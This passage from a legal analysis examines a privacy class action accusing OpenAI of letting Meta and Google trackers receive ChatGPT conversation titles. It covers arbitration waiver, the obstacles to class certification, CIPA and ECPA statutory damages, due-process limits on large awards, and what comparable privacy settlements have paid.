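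Published accounts of OpenAI's two motions don't mention arbitration. This is a little surprising, because MediaPost quotes OpenAI as arguing that Couture "consented to OpenAI's terms of use and privacy policy". If she accepted the terms, she would seem to have accepted their arbitration clause too, unless she opted out. OpenAI may prefer a public ruling that its policies defeat such claims, since a win in arbitration wouldn't discourage other plaintiffs. Or it may fear that thousands of users would file individual arbitration claims, for which companies often have to pay most of the fees.

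The longer OpenAI waits to seek arbitration, the harder it will be to get. In *Morgan v. Sundance* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a company can lose its right to arbitrate by choosing to litigate, even if the delay hasn't harmed the other side. Asking a judge to rule that all of a plaintiff's claims are barred looks like such a choice, and OpenAI has done it twice. It could have protected itself by stating in its motions that it reserved the right to arbitrate, but it is unclear from the press reports whether it did.

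Even if OpenAI can no longer send Couture to arbitration, it may still use the arbitration clause against other users. In *O'Connor v. Uber* (2018), the Ninth Circuit reversed certification of a class of drivers, partly because many of them had agreed to arbitrate. But OpenAI could lose the right to use the clause against other users too. In *Hill v. Xerox* (2023), the same court held that a company had given up its right to arbitrate against class members by the way it litigated before certification.

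Two recent attempts to enforce terms against chatbot users failed: xAI's in the Grok case and Microsoft's in an antitrust suit. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, Microsoft could not force ChatGPT users into arbitration over claims that it had made OpenAI use only Microsoft's cloud computing. OpenAI would have a more direct argument than Microsoft because the terms are its own, but it would still have to show that users had seen and accepted them.

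### Why certification would be difficult

Bursor & Fisher write that Couture knows of "no special difficulty" that would prevent her from running the case as a class action. OpenAI will certainly disagree. The main dispute will probably be over predominance, the requirement that shared questions outweigh individual ones.

Two hypothetical users show how claims could differ. Ana had a free account, used Chrome and stayed logged in to Facebook. In March 2026 she asked ChatGPT about a cancer diagnosis. Ben had a paid account, used Safari with its default settings and had no Facebook account. He asked for a cake recipe in May, after OpenAI had changed its privacy policy. Meta might have received the name of Ana's illness with her Facebook ID. It might have received nothing about Ben, and even if it had learned about the cake recipe, he would struggle to show an injury.

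A jury's decision on Ana's claim would therefore not settle Ben's. They might also have made different cookie choices and known different things about the trackers. OpenAI could argue that anyone who read about the trackers in the news in May and kept using the site had accepted them. A similar argument worked in *Brown v. Google*, the private browsing case, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in 2022 to certify a damages class because users might have learned about Google's data collection from different sources. She did certify a class that could ask for an injunction.

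Couture's best reply is that OpenAI put the same code on the same website and published the same policies for everyone, so nobody needs to question a million people to find out what the Pixel did. Meta's and Google's logs might show who was affected. The Ninth Circuit doesn't require a plaintiff to prove in advance that there is an easy way to identify class members, and in *Olean v. Bumble Bee* (2022) it rejected a rule that a class can never include more than a few uninjured people. But to separate chats about cancer from chats about cake, someone would have to go through the titles of private conversations, which is awkward in a lawsuit about other companies seeing those titles. Software could do most of the sorting, though the parties might argue for months about what counts as sensitive.

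She now has a helpful precedent in a case against Meta. Around early November 2026, a federal judge in California certified four classes of Facebook users who say that Meta collected their health information through tracking tools on healthcare providers' websites. According to Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*, the judge rejected Meta's arguments against predominance.

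However, Meta's users had more in common than ChatGPT's do. They all had Facebook accounts and had used healthcare providers' websites, so the judge didn't have to consider a class whose data ranged from diagnoses to recipes.

Couture could narrow her class to resemble the one in the Meta case. She might limit it to people with free accounts who were logged in to Facebook and whose conversation titles reached Meta, or to people whose titles were about health. A narrower class would be easier to certify but would reduce the damages, and Couture would have to belong to it herself.

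If Huff refuses to certify a class, Couture can continue alone, but most other users would probably get nothing. Courts generally apply a one-year time limit to CIPA claims, and the federal law allows two years from when a person had a reasonable chance to discover the violation. A proposed class action pauses the time limit for the people it covers, at least for the federal claim. If certification fails, the remaining time starts running again and each of them has to sue separately. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *China Agritech v. Resh* (2018), they can't rely on that pause to start a new class action after the time limit has passed.

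### What the statutes could add up to

CIPA allows $5,000 per violation or three times a person's actual damages, whichever is greater. Tripling gives the larger amount only if the person lost more than about $1,667, which few users could show. Under the ECPA, users can get $10,000 or $100 for each day of violation, whichever is greater, so the daily rate matters only after 100 days.

This table illustrates what one million class members would receive in total. It is not an estimate of what OpenAI might owe.

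| Law | Assumption | Per person | One million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIPA | One violation each | $5,000 | $5 billion |
| CIPA | Ten violations each | $50,000 | $50 billion |
| ECPA | Violations on 100 days or fewer | $10,000 | $10 billion |
| ECPA | Violations on 200 days | $20,000 | $20 billion |

Much of the CIPA total depends on what "per violation" means. Couture could argue that every conversation title OpenAI sent was a separate violation, while OpenAI could argue that one continuous practice was one violation for each user. Someone with ten conversations could be entitled to $50,000 on Couture's reading and $5,000 on OpenAI's.

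The federal figure is harder to multiply by the number of violations. Bursor & Fisher ask for $10,000 or $100 a day "for each violation", but the statute sets the $100 rate for each day of violation and doesn't specify that the $10,000 applies per violation. If OpenAI had violated the law every day from 1 January 2025 until Couture sued, the daily rate would give her $49,800. Nothing published so far shows that the trackers ran for that long.

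The CIPA rows also assume a million Californians. California has about 12% of the US population, so a million users spread evenly across the country would include roughly 120,000 Californians. At one violation each, their CIPA damages would be about $600 million.

### Why the real figure would be lower

Under the ECPA, a court "may" award these damages, and several federal appeals courts have concluded that a judge can refuse them. Those courts have generally treated this as a choice between the full amount and nothing, so Huff might not be able to award a smaller sum. CIPA's damages section doesn't expressly give judges the same choice.

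A judge can also consider the size of the damages when deciding whether to certify a class. In *Campbell v. Facebook* (2016), users complained that Facebook scanned links in their private messages. Judge Phyllis Hamilton refused to certify a damages class, partly because many users seemed to have suffered little or no harm and $10,000 each could be out of proportion. Deciding who deserved it would have meant looking at users one by one. OpenAI could make the same argument about people who asked ChatGPT for recipes.

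The US Constitution also limits total damages. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus*, a jury found that a company selling weight-loss products had made 1,850,440 unlawful automated calls. At the federal minimum of $500 a call, damages came to $925,220,000. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that a total like this can violate due process even if the amount for each call is lawful, but only in extreme cases, when the total is wholly out of proportion to the offence. It told the trial judge to reconsider the total.

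The court suggested that the judge consider, among other things, what each person would receive, how serious and persistent the violations were, how blameworthy the company was, and what courts had awarded in similar cases. One CIPA violation for each of a million people would total more than five times the ViSalus amount. OpenAI could add that it had used ordinary marketing software and that most titles were harmless. Couture could answer that sending a company the name of someone's illness is worse than an unwanted phone call, and that legislators chose a large figure as a deterrent. The due process argument would help OpenAI only after a loss, though, because a judge can't assess the total before knowing the number of violations.

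### What similar cases have paid

*Rodriguez v. Google* is a useful guide to count IV because the jury found Google liable for the same two kinds of privacy claim. The plaintiffs had turned off Google's Web & App Activity setting, but Google still collected data about what they did in other companies' apps. In September 2025 the jury awarded about $425.7 million of the more than $31 billion the plaintiffs had asked for.

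The award is large in total, but it covered about 98 million people. The other cases in this table ended in settlements. The three health organisations had used tracking tools on their websites or apps. The averages are before lawyers' fees and costs.

| Case | Total | People covered | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rodriguez v. Google*, 2025 verdict | $425.7 million | About 98 million | $4.34 |
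| Facebook Internet Tracking, 2022 | $90 million | About 124 million | $0.73 |
| Kaiser Permanente, 2025 | Up to $47.5 million | About 13 million | $3.65 |
| Advocate Aurora Health, 2024 | $12.2 million | About 2.5 million | $4.90 |
| Novant Health, 2024 | $6.7 million | About 1.4 million | $4.90 |

At these rates, a million ChatGPT users would share between about $730,000 and $4.9 million, compared with $5 billion if each collected $5,000. The three health cases may make this estimate too high, because everyone in them had dealt with a healthcare provider. They may also make it too low, because most of those patients lived outside California or had weaker claims to fixed damages. Californians who can credibly threaten to collect $5,000 each should be able to bargain for more. In the Flo Health case, Google agreed to pay $48 million and Flo $8 million, while Meta went to trial and lost.

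People who file claims usually receive more than the average per class member because most members never file. Suppose OpenAI paid $4 million for a class of a million users and the lawyers took a quarter. If 5% of the users filed claims, each claimant would get $60.

Some privacy settlements pay the class no damages. Facebook settled *Campbell* by agreeing to explain its practices more clearly, and Google settled *Brown* by agreeing to delete or anonymise billions of records. OpenAI could offer to keep Meta's and Google's trackers off ChatGPT, which would require little change because it has already removed the ones that Bekos and colleagues found. Huff would have to approve any settlement that bound a class, and she could ask what users would gain from that promise. Deleting any data Meta and Google received would be worth more to users, but a settlement wouldn't bind either company unless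 it signed.
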